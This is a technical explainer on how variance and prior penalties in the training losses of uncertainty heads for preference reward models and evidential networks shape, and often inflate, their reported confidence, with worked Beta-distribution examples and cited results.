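# Do uncertainty heads trained alongside preference objectives learn to fake confidence?

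## What is an uncertainty head, and what would count as false confidence?

An uncertainty head is a small output layer on a neural network that estimates how uncertain the network's prediction is. The main network, or trunk, turns an input such as a question and an answer into a long list of numbers called features. One output layer turns those features into the prediction, and the uncertainty head turns them into a measure of uncertainty, usually the width of a range around the prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reason for building a head of this kind, which is that it needs only one network and one pass, while most established alternatives run a network many times or train several copies of it. If the estimate is reliable, a developer can use it to send uncertain cases to a human.

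An uncertainty head normally learns without labels for the correct uncertainty. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) presented this as a convenience, because the network could learn its variance from the loss on its predictions. But a head that learns only through a loss will output whatever lowers that loss, which may be more certainty than the data justify. This risk deserves a close look when the loss is a preference objective, which rewards ranking the response people preferred above the one they rejected. Developers use such objectives to shape the behavior of most chat models.

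### From votes to a preference probability

Suppose a hundred annotators read the same question with two candidate responses, A and B, and 70 of them prefer A. Splits like this are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found real disagreement on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, two datasets with several annotators per pair. Vague prompts or different tastes in length or complexity contributed to more than three quarters of these disagreements. People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and made the same choice 68% of the time.

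A pair of responses that splits annotators 70–30 is still more contested than the average pair. Two annotators drawn at random would agree on it 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), whereas *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement among its human annotators.

The Bradley–Terry model turns such votes into scores. It gives each response a number r and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

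P(A ≻ B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of about 0.85 yields 70%.

A reward model is a language model with an output layer that returns this score. Training minimizes −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) over many comparisons, and developers then use the scores to train a second model, the policy, which writes the answers. If each of the hundred votes is a separate training example, the average loss on the pair is lowest when the predicted probability that A is preferred is 70%. But many developers keep only the majority verdict, so the label is always A and the loss keeps falling as the predicted probability approaches 100%.

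Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) writes the score of a response as β ln(π/π_ref), where π is the probability that the policy assigns to the response, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model, and β is a constant. The rest of the loss is the same as before.

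With β at 0.1, a 70% preference for A requires the policy to raise the odds of writing A over B to about 4,800 times the reference model's odds. The probability of writing a response is therefore a poor guide to the share of people who would prefer it. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes the same distinction and argues that DPO pushes the probability of writing a response toward overconfidence.

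### The same mean with different certainty

The predicted probability that one response beats the other is the mean preference, μ. A value of 0.7 leaves open how much stands behind it, since seven votes out of ten and 700 out of a thousand give the same figure. The Beta distribution can express the difference. It is a distribution over the unknown share itself, with two positive parameters a and b. Their sum is the concentration, τ = a + b, and the mean is μ = a/τ. The variance is

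Var = μ(1 − μ)/(τ + 1),

so at a fixed mean a higher concentration always gives a narrower distribution.

| Distribution | μ | τ | Standard deviation | Central 95% interval | Mean after ten more votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.5 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.09–0.91 | 0.14 |
| Beta(200, 200) | 0.5 | 400 | 0.025 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.49 |
| Beta(7, 3) | 0.7 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.40–0.93 | 0.35 |
| Beta(700, 300) | 0.7 | 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.67–0.73 | 0.69 |

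Beta(2, 2) and Beta(200, 200) give the same prediction for the next vote, but that vote shifts the mean of the first much more than the second. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, illustrate this with coins. For an observer who starts with no opinion, one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a 50% chance of heads, but one further head moves the first estimate to 60% and the second only to about 51%. They showed nine language models 64 tosses and measured how far new tosses shifted the answer. An ideal observer would give the old evidence a weight of 64 tosses. The models gave it a weight of 20 to 53 tosses when they read the tosses in sequence, and 9 to 151 when they read a summary of the counts. A correct mean therefore doesn't show that a model weighs its evidence correctly.

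The Dirichlet distribution serves the same purpose when there are more than two outcomes. It has one positive parameter per outcome, and τ is again their sum. For example, if annotators may also declare a tie, a Dirichlet with parameters 6, 3 and 1 gives mean shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, with a concentration τ of 10. The variance formula applies to each outcome.

If a person's view of the pair starts as a Beta(a, b) distribution, each vote for A adds one to a and each vote for B adds one to b. Evidential learning uses the same arithmetic. It trains one network to output the parameters of a distribution over probabilities in a single pass. Sensoy and colleagues applied this approach to deep classifiers in 2018. In the usual version, each outcome's parameter starts at 1 and whatever the network adds counts as "evidence", so Beta(7, 3) represents six imaginary votes for A and two for B.

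Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, call these additions pseudo-counts that depend on the input. The network's weights produce these numbers without counting anything, and the mathematics of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions lets us interpret them as counts of observations. Wang (2026), in *Supervised Evidential Learning in Next-Token Prediction*, objects that a network's output does not become a measure of knowledge merely because the network emits it.

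### How a head produces the numbers

The head is often a single linear layer, which multiplies the trunk's features by learned weights and adds up the results. A concentration can't be negative, so the head passes the sum through a function such as softplus, log(1 + e^x), which is positive everywhere and close to x when x is large.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built a reward model of this kind. It returns two numbers for each response, a utility u and a confidence score s, and combines them as

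μ = σ(u_A − u_B) and τ = softplus(s_A) + softplus(s_B) + 1.

With a utility gap of 0.85 and confidence scores of 4.5 for both responses, the mean is 0.7 and the concentration is about 10, which gives roughly Beta(7, 3). If training pushes both confidence scores up to 500 without any new votes, the mean stays at 0.7, but the concentration passes 1,000 and the standard deviation shrinks about tenfold.

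*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar split in a model that scores the steps of a solution. The mean comes from the probabilities of the words "Yes" and "No", and a separate linear head outputs the concentration.

In the older evidential design, the mean and the concentration are less independent. Every parameter is at least 1, so a sharp prediction requires a high concentration. Wang proves a bound which implies that, with two outcomes, a mean of 0.99 requires a concentration of at least 100, however little data the network has seen.

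### Disagreement and ignorance

The next vote can be hard to predict for two reasons. People may really differ, as in the 70–30 pair, where a model with the exact split would still mispredict 30% of individual votes. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more votes will not reduce it. The model's estimate of the split may also be uncertain. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data should reduce it. With a Beta distribution, the two parts add up exactly to the variance of a single vote, μ(1 − μ), which is 0.21 at a mean of 0.7. The epistemic part is μ(1 − μ)/(τ + 1), and the rest is aleatoric. The epistemic part is 0.019 under Beta(7, 3) and 0.0002 under Beta(700, 300), while the aleatoric part is near 0.2 in both.

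Papers apply the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to different outputs. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) use a head that outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve over rewards, and they treat that spread as aleatoric. They estimate epistemic uncertainty by comparing three separately trained models. Gao and colleagues note that most researchers treat the uncertainty from a standard evidential network as epistemic. Liu and colleagues call it distributional uncertainty instead, because such a network has one fixed set of weights and so does not capture uncertainty about the weights. The distinction matters in practice because Kendall and Gal found that a network that models only aleatoric uncertainty cannot identify inputs unlike its training data.

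Researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty means. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a case in which only two contradictory possibilities remain, such as everybody preferring A or everybody preferring B. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining possibilities, but close to zero if it means the number of possibilities still open. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the idea that epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data can reduce. It constructs an uncertainty that no amount of data from the usual source can reduce but that a single observation of another type removes entirely. Dividing uncertainty into ignorance and disagreement works well enough for a pair of responses and a pool of voters, but a head's label does not establish which of the two its number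 tracks.

### What would count as false confidence

A useful head would have a calibrated mean, a variance of the right size and a correct ranking of cases by risk, but a head can have some of these properties without the others. The mean is calibrated if, across all the pairs to which the model assigns 70%, about 70% of votes go to the favored response. The variance is the right size if the true splits for those pairs scatter around 70% about as widely as the head reports. The ranking is correct if errors become more frequent as reported uncertainty rises. Multiplying every concentration by a hundred would not change the mean or the ranking by concentration, but it would make every interval about ten times too narrow. A head that gave every pair a concentration of 10 might have intervals of the right width on average but would be useless for choosing which pairs to check.

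Ordinary reward models, which have no separate uncertainty head, can also fail to identify the response pairs that annotators disagree on. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small predicted margin between two responses identifies these pairs. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair with disagreement has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen pair with agreement. Guessing would score 0.5. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority preferences scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2.

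False confidence is reporting more certainty than the model's evidence or past errors justify. A narrow distribution can be justified: Beta(700, 300) is the right report after a thousand votes. The same report is falsely confident if the model has little evidence, or if the vote shares on comparable pairs range from 50% to 90%. The most direct test is to collect many votes on each of a set of new pairs and check how often the reported 95% intervals contain the measured share. If they contain it for only 60% of pairs, the head is overconfident, regardless of its average accuracy.

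Most datasets have only one or a few votes per pair, so researchers pool pairs. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that report uncertainty, groups predictions by their lower bounds and penalizes a group when its average lower bound exceeds the observed share of votes. It also counts confident errors, cases in which the reward ranges of the two responses do not overlap and the model favors the one the annotator rejected. On contested pairs, a model that predicted the 70–30 split perfectly would be confident and still "err" on 30% of single votes. A high rate of confident errors is therefore evidence of false confidence only where it exceeds the disagreement the model predicts.

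Error counts on familiar data can also miss false confidence, so a further test is to change the evidence and see how the concentration responds. It should fall on an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data, and it should be lower after training on a hundred comparisons of a given kind than after training on ten thousand. If the data stay the same and only a setting of the loss changes, it should stay roughly the same. It did not in Wang's experiments, which trained a small character-level language model on the same text with and without a regularizing term in the loss. The median concentration on test text was 55 with the term and 22,061 without it, so the extra certainty came from the loss.

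"Faking" here does not imply intent. An uncertainty head can produce false confidence just because the weights in its linear layer have drifted toward large values. Calling false confidence strategic deception would require evidence that the network computes a more accurate estimate somewhere and outputs a different one because of its effect on the reader.

The confidence a model states in words is also separate from the output of an uncertainty head. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), a prompt asks the model to write a percentage after it has answered. That percentage is generated text, and it need not match a readout of the model's internal features. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) compared statements with feature readouts as ways to predict which ingredients a model would leave out of its recipes. The model's own statement predicted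 its behavior with 87.8% accuracy, about four points better than the best classifier trained on its internal features. Evidence about a model's statements therefore does not carry over to readouts of its features, or vice versa.

### Where the head sits

An uncertainty head can sit in three places, and it measures something different in each. A head on a reward model, as in the work of Hong and colleagues, estimates uncertainty about which response people prefer. A head beside a policy estimates uncertainty about text the policy has written. For example, the modules in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) read a language model's attention patterns to flag individual claims that may be false. A head on the prompt works before any answer exists. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) predicts in one pass how widely the meanings of possible answers would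 vary, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses the model's features to estimate whether it will succeed at the task.

The position also affects what training can distort. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* fits its classifier to a frozen language model, so training the classifier cannot alter the features it uses. When a developer instead trains a shared trunk on both the head's loss and a preference loss, each loss can change the features the other depends on.

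## What does a penalty on variance teach the head?

A penalty on variance teaches an uncertainty head to output a narrow distribution, even when the data do not justify one. Some developers add this penalty deliberately, but it can also arise unintentionally, because several standard methods for training these heads assign a higher loss to wider distributions.

### Squared error adds the variance to the loss

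Let o be a single vote on a pair of responses, equal to 1 if the annotator prefers A and 0 if the annotator prefers B. A model that outputs only a probability μ has a squared error of (μ − o)². An uncertainty head outputs a whole Beta distribution, so the developer needs a way to compare a distribution with one vote. A common choice is to average the squared error over every probability p, weighted by the distribution. The error p − o is the sum of p − μ and μ − o, and p − μ averages to zero. Squaring and averaging therefore gives

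E[(p − o)²] = (μ − o)² + μ(1 − μ)/(τ + 1).

The first part is the error of the mean, and the second is the variance of the Beta distribution. The concentration τ appears only in the second part, in the denominator, so raising τ always lowers the loss.

If the head predicts the correct mean of 0.7 for the pair that splits annotators 70–30, the first part of the loss averages 0.21 over the votes. The total loss is 0.28 at τ = 2 and 0.22 at τ = 20, and it approaches 0.21 as τ grows.

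The formula gives the average error of someone who draws a random probability from the distribution before each vote and uses it as the prediction. Scatter around 0.7 makes those predictions worse, so it is best to predict 0.7 every time. For a person whose distribution comes from real evidence, the extra error is a reasonable measure of how much ignorance worsens their predictions. But training can change the head's distribution, and the narrowest one has the lowest loss.

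The variance part does not contain o, so a vote for B pushes the concentration up just as a vote for A does, even though it lowers the mean. Disagreement among annotators therefore never widens the distribution. The push toward certainty is also proportional to μ(1 − μ), so at the same concentration it is strongest on the most contested pairs. It is about five times as strong on an evenly split pair as on one where the model gives A a 95% chance.

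No finite concentration minimizes the loss, so the head's output depends on when and how training stops. The gradient that raises τ is 49 times weaker at τ = 20 than at τ = 2. If plain gradient descent acted directly on τ, the concentration would grow roughly as the cube root of the number of steps, so ten times as much training would about double it. Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales its steps so that even a weak gradient, if steady, moves a parameter by about one learning rate per step. The concentration could then grow in proportion to training time, even with no new votes.

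### The penalty also moves the predicted preference

Moving the mean toward 0 or 1 also lowers the variance, because μ(1 − μ) is largest at 0.5. To see the effect, hold τ fixed and let only the mean vary. If a share q of annotators prefers A, the mean with the lowest expected loss is

μ = q + (q − ½)/τ,

with 0 and 1 as the limits. For the 70–30 pair at τ = 2, the best mean is 0.8. The loss there is about 0.273, compared with 0.28 at the correct mean of 0.7. At the same concentration, the best prediction for any pair with a true share above about 83% is 100%. Only an exact tie escapes the distortion.

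The distortion shrinks as the concentration rises, to 0.71 at τ = 20. Keeping the concentration low, for example with a prior penalty, can therefore make the mean less accurate unless another term corrects it.

A heavier penalty has a larger effect. If the developer multiplies the variance term by three and τ stays at 2, the squared terms in μ cancel, and the best mean is 1 for any pair with a majority. The head would then predict unanimous agreement even on a pair that splits annotators 51–49.

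These calculations apply to heads that set the mean and the concentration separately, as the reward model of Hong and colleagues does. In the older evidential design, a sharp mean requires a high concentration, and τ = 2 allows only a mean of 0.5. The two ways of reducing the variance, sharpening the mean and raising the concentration, work together in that design.

### Log loss can contain the same penalty

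Preference models usually train on log loss, which is −log p for a vote for A and −log(1 − p) for a vote for B. Averaging this loss over a Beta(a, b) distribution for p gives ψ(τ) − ψ(a) for a vote for A and ψ(τ) − ψ(b) for a vote for B. Here τ = a + b, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

The logarithm in these expressions penalizes variance, even though they contain no explicit variance term. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The average loss on a vote for A is 0.40, compared with 0.36 for a definite prediction of 0.7. Lowering p adds more to the log loss than raising it by the same amount removes, so any spread around the same mean raises the average loss.

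The table shows the average loss on the 70–30 pair when the mean is 0.7. The last column applies log loss to the mean alone.

| Concentration τ | Expected squared error | Expected log loss | Log loss of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| No upper limit | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Once τ is large, the spread adds about 1/(2τ) to the expected log loss, regardless of how the annotators split.

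The Bradley–Terry loss behaves the same way when it is computed on randomly drawn scores. Suppose the head outputs a bell curve for the gap between the two scores, centered on 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% preference. The average loss on the 70–30 pair is 0.61 with no spread and about 0.71 with a standard deviation of 1. Training on sampled score gaps therefore pushes the standard deviation toward zero.

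If the developer averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, the loss depends only on μ, not on the concentration τ. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on a single predicted probability doesn't depend on τ either. If a developer adds a variance penalty to either loss, the penalty is the only term that acts on τ, so nothing stops the concentration from rising.

### The 2018 evidential loss and its revisions

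In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) considered all three losses in the table and chose expected squared error because the other two produced "excessively high belief masses" and less stable results in their experiments. Belief mass is the evidence for an outcome divided by the concentration. With two outcomes, their squared loss is twice the formula above because it counts the same error once for A and once for B.

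They left the theoretical reason for these results to future work, but the slopes of the losses may explain them in part. When a label always names the same outcome, the loss keeps falling as the mean approaches 1, and in their design, moving the mean closer to 1 takes ever more evidence. At a predicted 99%, the slope of log loss is about fifty times that of squared error, so training with log loss keeps increasing the evidence long after training with squared error has nearly stopped doing so.

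Sensoy and colleagues also defended the squared loss on theoretical grounds. They proved that its variance part is always smaller than its error part on a labeled example, and argued that the loss shrinks the variance "only when the generated evidence leads to a better data fit." The formula contradicts the second claim. Beta(7, 3) and Beta(700, 300) have the same mean and fit the votes equally well, but the expected squared error on the 70–30 pair falls from 0.229 with the first to 0.210 with the second. The variance part can have this effect despite being smaller, because even a small term can determine the concentration when no other term opposes it. Their other two propositions concern only the error part.

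The full 2018 loss also includes a prior penalty, but on each example it applies only to evidence for outcomes other than the labeled one.

Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *R-EDL*, removed the variance term, leaving the squared error of the mean, (μ − o)² summed over outcomes, as the loss. They argued that the variance term "keeps requiring an infinite amount of evidence" and turns the distribution into a single point, which defeats the purpose of having a distribution. They also made the prior weight tunable. This weight sets the constant added to the evidence for each outcome, which the 2018 version fixes at 1.

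The R-EDL paper trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, and tested whether the reported uncertainty separated them from images of house numbers. It measured the separation by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 100 is perfect. The 2018 method scored 79.12 and R-EDL scored 85.00. Putting the variance term back into R-EDL lowered its score to 84.04. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of other objects, the variance term lowered the score by only 0.14 points, from 87.73 to 87.59.

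Removing the variance term from the 2018 method, with the prior weight unchanged, appeared to help much more, raising the score on house numbers by 4.12 points to 83.24. In the authors' later experiments, the 2018 method was a stronger baseline, scoring 82.32 on the same images, and the same change added only 1.98 points, about half the original gain.

Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) reported those later experiments in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, which introduced Re-EDL, a version that also drops the prior penalty. They tested every combination of the three changes and averaged the scores over six sets of unfamiliar images.

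| Prior penalty | Prior weight | Score with variance term | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Fixed | 82.32 | 82.36 |
| Kept | Tuned | 83.75 | 83.73 |
| Removed | Fixed | 84.50 | 85.12 |
| Removed | Tuned | 84.48 | 85.46 |

Removing the variance term made almost no difference when the prior penalty was in place. Without the prior penalty, the variance term added 0.62 or 0.98 points, while the standard deviations over five runs were between 0.8 and 1.8 points. The full set of changes improved on the 2018 method by 3.14 points, and a small share of that came from the variance term.

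These scores depend only on ranking, so they do not refute the argument against the variance term. The amount of evidence the networks output is more informative about scale. With the prior penalty on, networks trained with the 2018 loss assigned an average of 283 units of evidence to the correct class of a test image, compared with 70 when Chen and colleagues removed the variance term and tuned the prior weight. With the prior penalty off, the figures were 1,123 and 830. These figures do not isolate the effect of the variance term, because the prior weight also changed. It was 1 in the 2018 method, but R-EDL and Re-EDL used 0.1 with the prior penalty on and 0.8 with it off. A network with a smaller prior weight needs proportionally less evidence to reach the same mean, which alone could explain most of both drops.

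Removing the term did not make the concentration a reliable count of evidence. Re-EDL still assigned the unfamiliar images an average of 302 units of evidence. Its labels always give one class a probability of 1, so a low loss still requires a mean close to 1 for that class and therefore a high concentration. The network separated familiar from unfamiliar images well because it assigned even more evidence to the familiar ones.

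### A reward model whose standard deviation shrank

The clearest case in preference modeling is the Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM) of Lou and colleagues, which learns from ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. For each attribute, the head outputs the mean m and standard deviation d of a bell curve, and the model combines the attribute scores into one reward. Lou and colleagues trained the head with two different losses, which have opposite effects on d.

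The first is the likelihood loss. For a human rating R it equals, apart from a constant,

(R − m)²/(2d²) + log d.

The first term rises sharply when d is too small for the error, and the second rises as d grows, so the loss is lowest when d matches the typical size of the errors. If ratings scatter around m with a standard deviation of 1, the average loss is 0.5 at d = 1 and about 4,995 at d = 0.01.

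The second is a regression loss. Training draws a random score from the bell curve and takes its squared distance from the human rating. On average this equals

(m − R)² + d²,

which is the same decomposition as for the Beta distribution. With the same ratings, the average loss is 2 at d = 1 and 1.0001 at d = 0.01, so the head lowers its loss by reporting almost no uncertainty about ratings that vary widely.

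In an appendix, Lou and colleagues show that the slope of the regression loss with respect to log d is 2d². This slope is always positive and does not depend on the rating or the error, so training lowers d for every input, including those the model scores badly. In their experiments, d fell to about 0.01, while the likelihood version kept what they call a reasonable variance for all attributes.

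The regression version still ranked responses better. RewardBench is a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and a reward model is correct on a prompt when it scores the better response higher. The table shows the results for URMs built on two existing reward models. The single-score version replaces the uncertainty head with a layer that outputs only a number.

| Version | Built on Skywork-RM | Built on Fsfairx-RM |
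|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Single score | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Regression loss | 92.9 | 89.9 |
| Likelihood loss | 91.7 | 87.6 |

Lou and colleagues suggest that random noise in the sampled scores made the regression version more robust. But the comparison is uneven because each regression model averages the weights of two models trained with different random seeds, while the likelihood models use no averaging. In a separate test, averaging improved the regression version and harmed the likelihood version. Lou and colleagues also expect the likelihood loss to do better on data less carefully prepared than HelpSteer2, the dataset they used. One component of the Skywork models used data that overlapped with RewardBench, which further complicates those results, though removing the component changed the scores little. The Fsfairx models did not have that component.

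The benchmark compares scores and ignores d, so a reward model's benchmark result doesn't suffer when its reported uncertainty collapses. A developer who chose between these versions by RewardBench alone would pick the one with the less informative uncertainty. Lou and colleagues instead used the likelihood version for their work on uncertainty, including experiments in which they filtered training data and penalized uncertain responses during reinforcement learning.

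They did interpret the shrunken standard deviation positively. In their view, it becomes "more of an indicator of URM's confidence and familiarity" with the input and no longer describes variation in human preferences. One plausible mechanism assumes that a linear layer computes log d from the trunk's features, the trunk stays fixed, and training uses plain gradient descent. Each training example then lowers log d for a new input by an amount that grows with the similarity between their features. An input that resembles many training examples would end up with a smaller d than one that resembles few, so d could rank inputs by familiarity.

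Such a ranking would still be a poor guide to whether the model is right. A common type of question on which raters disagree sharply would get a small d, because the penalty pushes d down regardless of the errors. The layer's constant term also falls throughout training, which lowers d on inputs the model has never seen. An unusual input could even get the smallest d if its features were large in the direction that training examples share. Longer training would reduce every value further, so a threshold chosen for one training run might be useless for another.

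Lou and colleagues did not test the familiarity interpretation directly. Their out-of-distribution experiment, on multiplication problems with random numbers, measured the likelihood version. That version output higher variance on the unfamiliar problems, but this does not show that the collapsed version would do the same.

### The same collapse in a robot simulator

A robotics case shows how far a sampled squared error can shrink a reported standard deviation. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined the Robotic World Model, a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move. Developers use such a network as a simulator for training the robot's controller. The released version has five output heads on one shared trunk, and each head predicts the robot's next state and a standard deviation for that prediction. The training doesn't involve human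 preferences, but it uses the same loss as URM's regression loss, which is the squared error of a random draw from the predicted distribution.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested the developers' claim that the released model's learned variance "captures aleatoric uncertainty effectively." Each head's standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than its error one step ahead (a fiftieth of a second) and 11,683 times smaller at 100 steps (two seconds). The developers took the small values as a sign that the robot's motion contains little noise.

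That interpretation has some basis, because a head that measures only noise should output a small value when noise is low, even if the model makes large errors for other reasons. To distinguish between the two explanations, Singh trained the same kind of head on artificial data with a known amount of noise, which varied 25-fold across the inputs. With the released loss, the head's predicted standard deviation was 22 times too small and did not follow the changes in noise. It came within 2% of the correct level when Singh used a likelihood loss, which the developers' code included but did not use.

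The speed of the collapse also suggests that the loss caused it. The simulator's code limits the standard deviation to a range and lets training adjust the limits. Across 81 training runs, the range moved by a median of 0.94 learning rates per step, about what Adam produces when the gradient keeps pointing in one direction. The stored variance is therefore evidence of how long the model trained, rather than of anything about the robot. Singh calculated that reaching the released model's stored values from the released starting point would take at least 45,737 steps, but the original paper reports 2,500. The paper's first author explained that the released code was several revisions removed from the setup that had trained the model.

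The collapsed values had no direct effect on the robot's controller, because its training measured uncertainty by the disagreement between the five heads and did not use each head's standard deviation. The problem also seems uncommon in related software. Singh inspected 13 public code bases and found that ten included this type of variance head, but only one could train it with the faulty loss. The audit covered one robot with one gait, and the recordings came from a physics simulator.

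In the robot model, replacing the loss with a likelihood loss stopped the collapse, but the head then predicted almost the same standard deviation for every input.

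## Does a penalty toward a prior make the reported confidence honest?

The usual remedy for excessive certainty is a prior penalty, which raises the loss as the reported distribution moves away from a fixed uninformative one. The penalty stops the distribution's concentration from rising without limit, but the level where it settles depends on the penalty's weight, which the developer chooses, and not on the amount of data behind the prediction.

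The uninformative distribution is normally uniform. For two outcomes it is Beta(1, 1), which treats every split of the votes as equally likely, and for more outcomes it is a Dirichlet with every parameter at 1. The penalty is a weight λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the uniform one. Narrowing Beta(7, 3) to Beta(700, 300) lowers the expected log loss on the 70–30 pair by 0.05 but raises the divergence by 2.2, so the narrower distribution has the lower total loss only if λ is below about 0.024.

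### A reward model with a finite optimum

Hong and colleagues use this penalty in ICRM (in-context reward modeling), their reward model with a two-output head. Besides the question and the response, the model reads N demonstrations, each containing another question with one preferred and one rejected response. A user can change the standard of judgment by changing the demonstrations, without retraining the model.

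As before, the difference in utilities sets the mean μ, and the confidence scores set the concentration τ. The loss on each comparison is

L = ψ(τ) − ψ(μτ) + λ(N) · KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ Beta(α₀, β₀)).

The first two terms are the expected log loss on a vote for the preferred response. The last term is the prior penalty, with α₀ = β₀ = 1. Its weight, λ(N) = λ/N, shrinks as the number of demonstrations N grows.

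Hong and colleagues prove that this loss has a single lowest point, at

τ* = α₀ + β₀ + 1/λ(N) and μ* = (α₀ + 1/λ(N))/τ*.

Let z be the unknown probability that people prefer the first response. The loss is the expected value of −log z plus λ times the divergence of the head's output from the prior. The proof shows that, apart from a constant, this sum equals λ times the divergence from a new distribution, which is the prior multiplied by z^(1/λ) and rescaled. If the prior is Beta(α₀, β₀), the new distribution is Beta(α₀ + 1/λ, β₀). The divergence is zero, and the loss is smallest, only when the head outputs this new distribution.

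One label thus counts as 1/λ votes added to the prior. At a weight of 1, the optimum is Beta(2, 1), the correct update after a single vote. At 0.1, it is Beta(11, 1), the update after ten votes for the same response. The predicted preference stops at 11/12, or about 92%, whereas without the penalty it would approach 100%. Hong and colleagues value this limit mainly as protection against reward models with extreme scores.

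The theorem assumes μ and τ can be chosen freely for each pair, but a real network computes them from shared weights and may stop training far from the optimum. ICRM's training lasted 512 updates.

The penalty also restrains the concentration only while the mean stays moderate. In a separate lemma, Hong and colleagues calculate how the loss changes as the mean approaches 1. The penalty pushes the mean back down but pushes the concentration up, because a distribution with an extreme mean and a low concentration piles up against 1, very far from uniform. At a mean of 0.99, the divergence from uniform is 7.9 with a concentration of 12 and only 3.6 with a concentration of 100. If something else held the mean at 0.99, such as a second preference loss on the same utilities, ICRM's loss would be lowest at a concentration of about 100, whether λ was 0.1 or 1.

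### Every pair gets the same concentration

The theorem covers a label that always names the same response. To extend it to contested pairs, let p be the share of annotators who prefer A. Swapping the two responses turns μ into 1 − μ and leaves τ unchanged, so a vote for B contributes −log(1 − z) where a vote for A contributes −log z. Averaged over the votes, the merged distribution is the prior multiplied by z^(p/λ) and (1 − z)^((1−p)/λ), and the optimum is

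Beta(α₀ + p/λ, β₀ + (1 − p)/λ).

The two parameters add up to α₀ + β₀ + 1/λ, as before. The share p affects the mean but cancels out of the concentration.

| Weight λ | Concentration for every pair | Optimum for the 70–30 pair | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean for a unanimous pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Beta(1.7, 1.3) | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 4 | Beta(2.4, 1.6) | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
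| 0.1 | 12 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 102 | Beta(71, 31) | 0.70 | 0.045 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 10,002 | Beta(7001, 3001) | 0.70 | 0.0046 | 0.9999 |

The formula doesn't include the number of votes because the loss adds the penalty once per vote. A hundred votes on a pair add a hundred log-loss terms and a hundred penalties, so the balance between them is the same as for one vote. In a proper Bayesian update, the prior counts once, and its influence fades as votes accumulate. With a uniform prior, 70 votes for A out of 100 give a posterior of Beta(71, 31). The penalized loss gives the same distribution at λ = 0.01, but it also gives a concentration of 102 for a pair with a single vote.

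A prior penalty can therefore make the reported confidence too low or too high. At λ = 1, a head trained on a thousand votes per pair would report about as much certainty as one vote justifies. At λ = 0.0001, a head trained on one vote per pair would report the certainty that ten thousand justify. A variance penalty always pushes toward more certainty, whereas a prior penalty produces false confidence only when λ is too small for the evidence. In both cases the concentration changes with a setting of the loss and not with the data, while an honest report would do the reverse.

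A constant concentration τ also makes the second output redundant. The reported variance, μ(1 − μ)/(τ + 1), then varies only with the mean μ, so sorting pairs by variance is the same as sorting them by how close the prediction is to 50%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can produce the same ranking without an uncertainty head.

The mean is slightly off, at (p + λ)/(1 + 2λ), which is always closer to 50% than the true share. A variance penalty distorts the mean in the opposite direction. The developer knows λ, so the shift toward 50% is easy to undo. The penalty toward a prior also changes the split between disagreement and ignorance. On a unanimous pair the aleatoric part should be zero, but at the optimum it is 0.17 for λ = 1 and 0.07 for λ = 0.1.

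### More training data, the same uncertainty

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) proved the general result in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Theorem 5.1). A network trained with an expected log loss and this kind of penalty fits a fixed target distribution, whatever the size of the training set. For a classifier with several classes, the target is a Dirichlet with parameters α₀ + η/λ, where η is the list of true class probabilities for the input. The contested pair above is the two-class case. The theorem describes the best possible fit by a flexible network with unlimited data.

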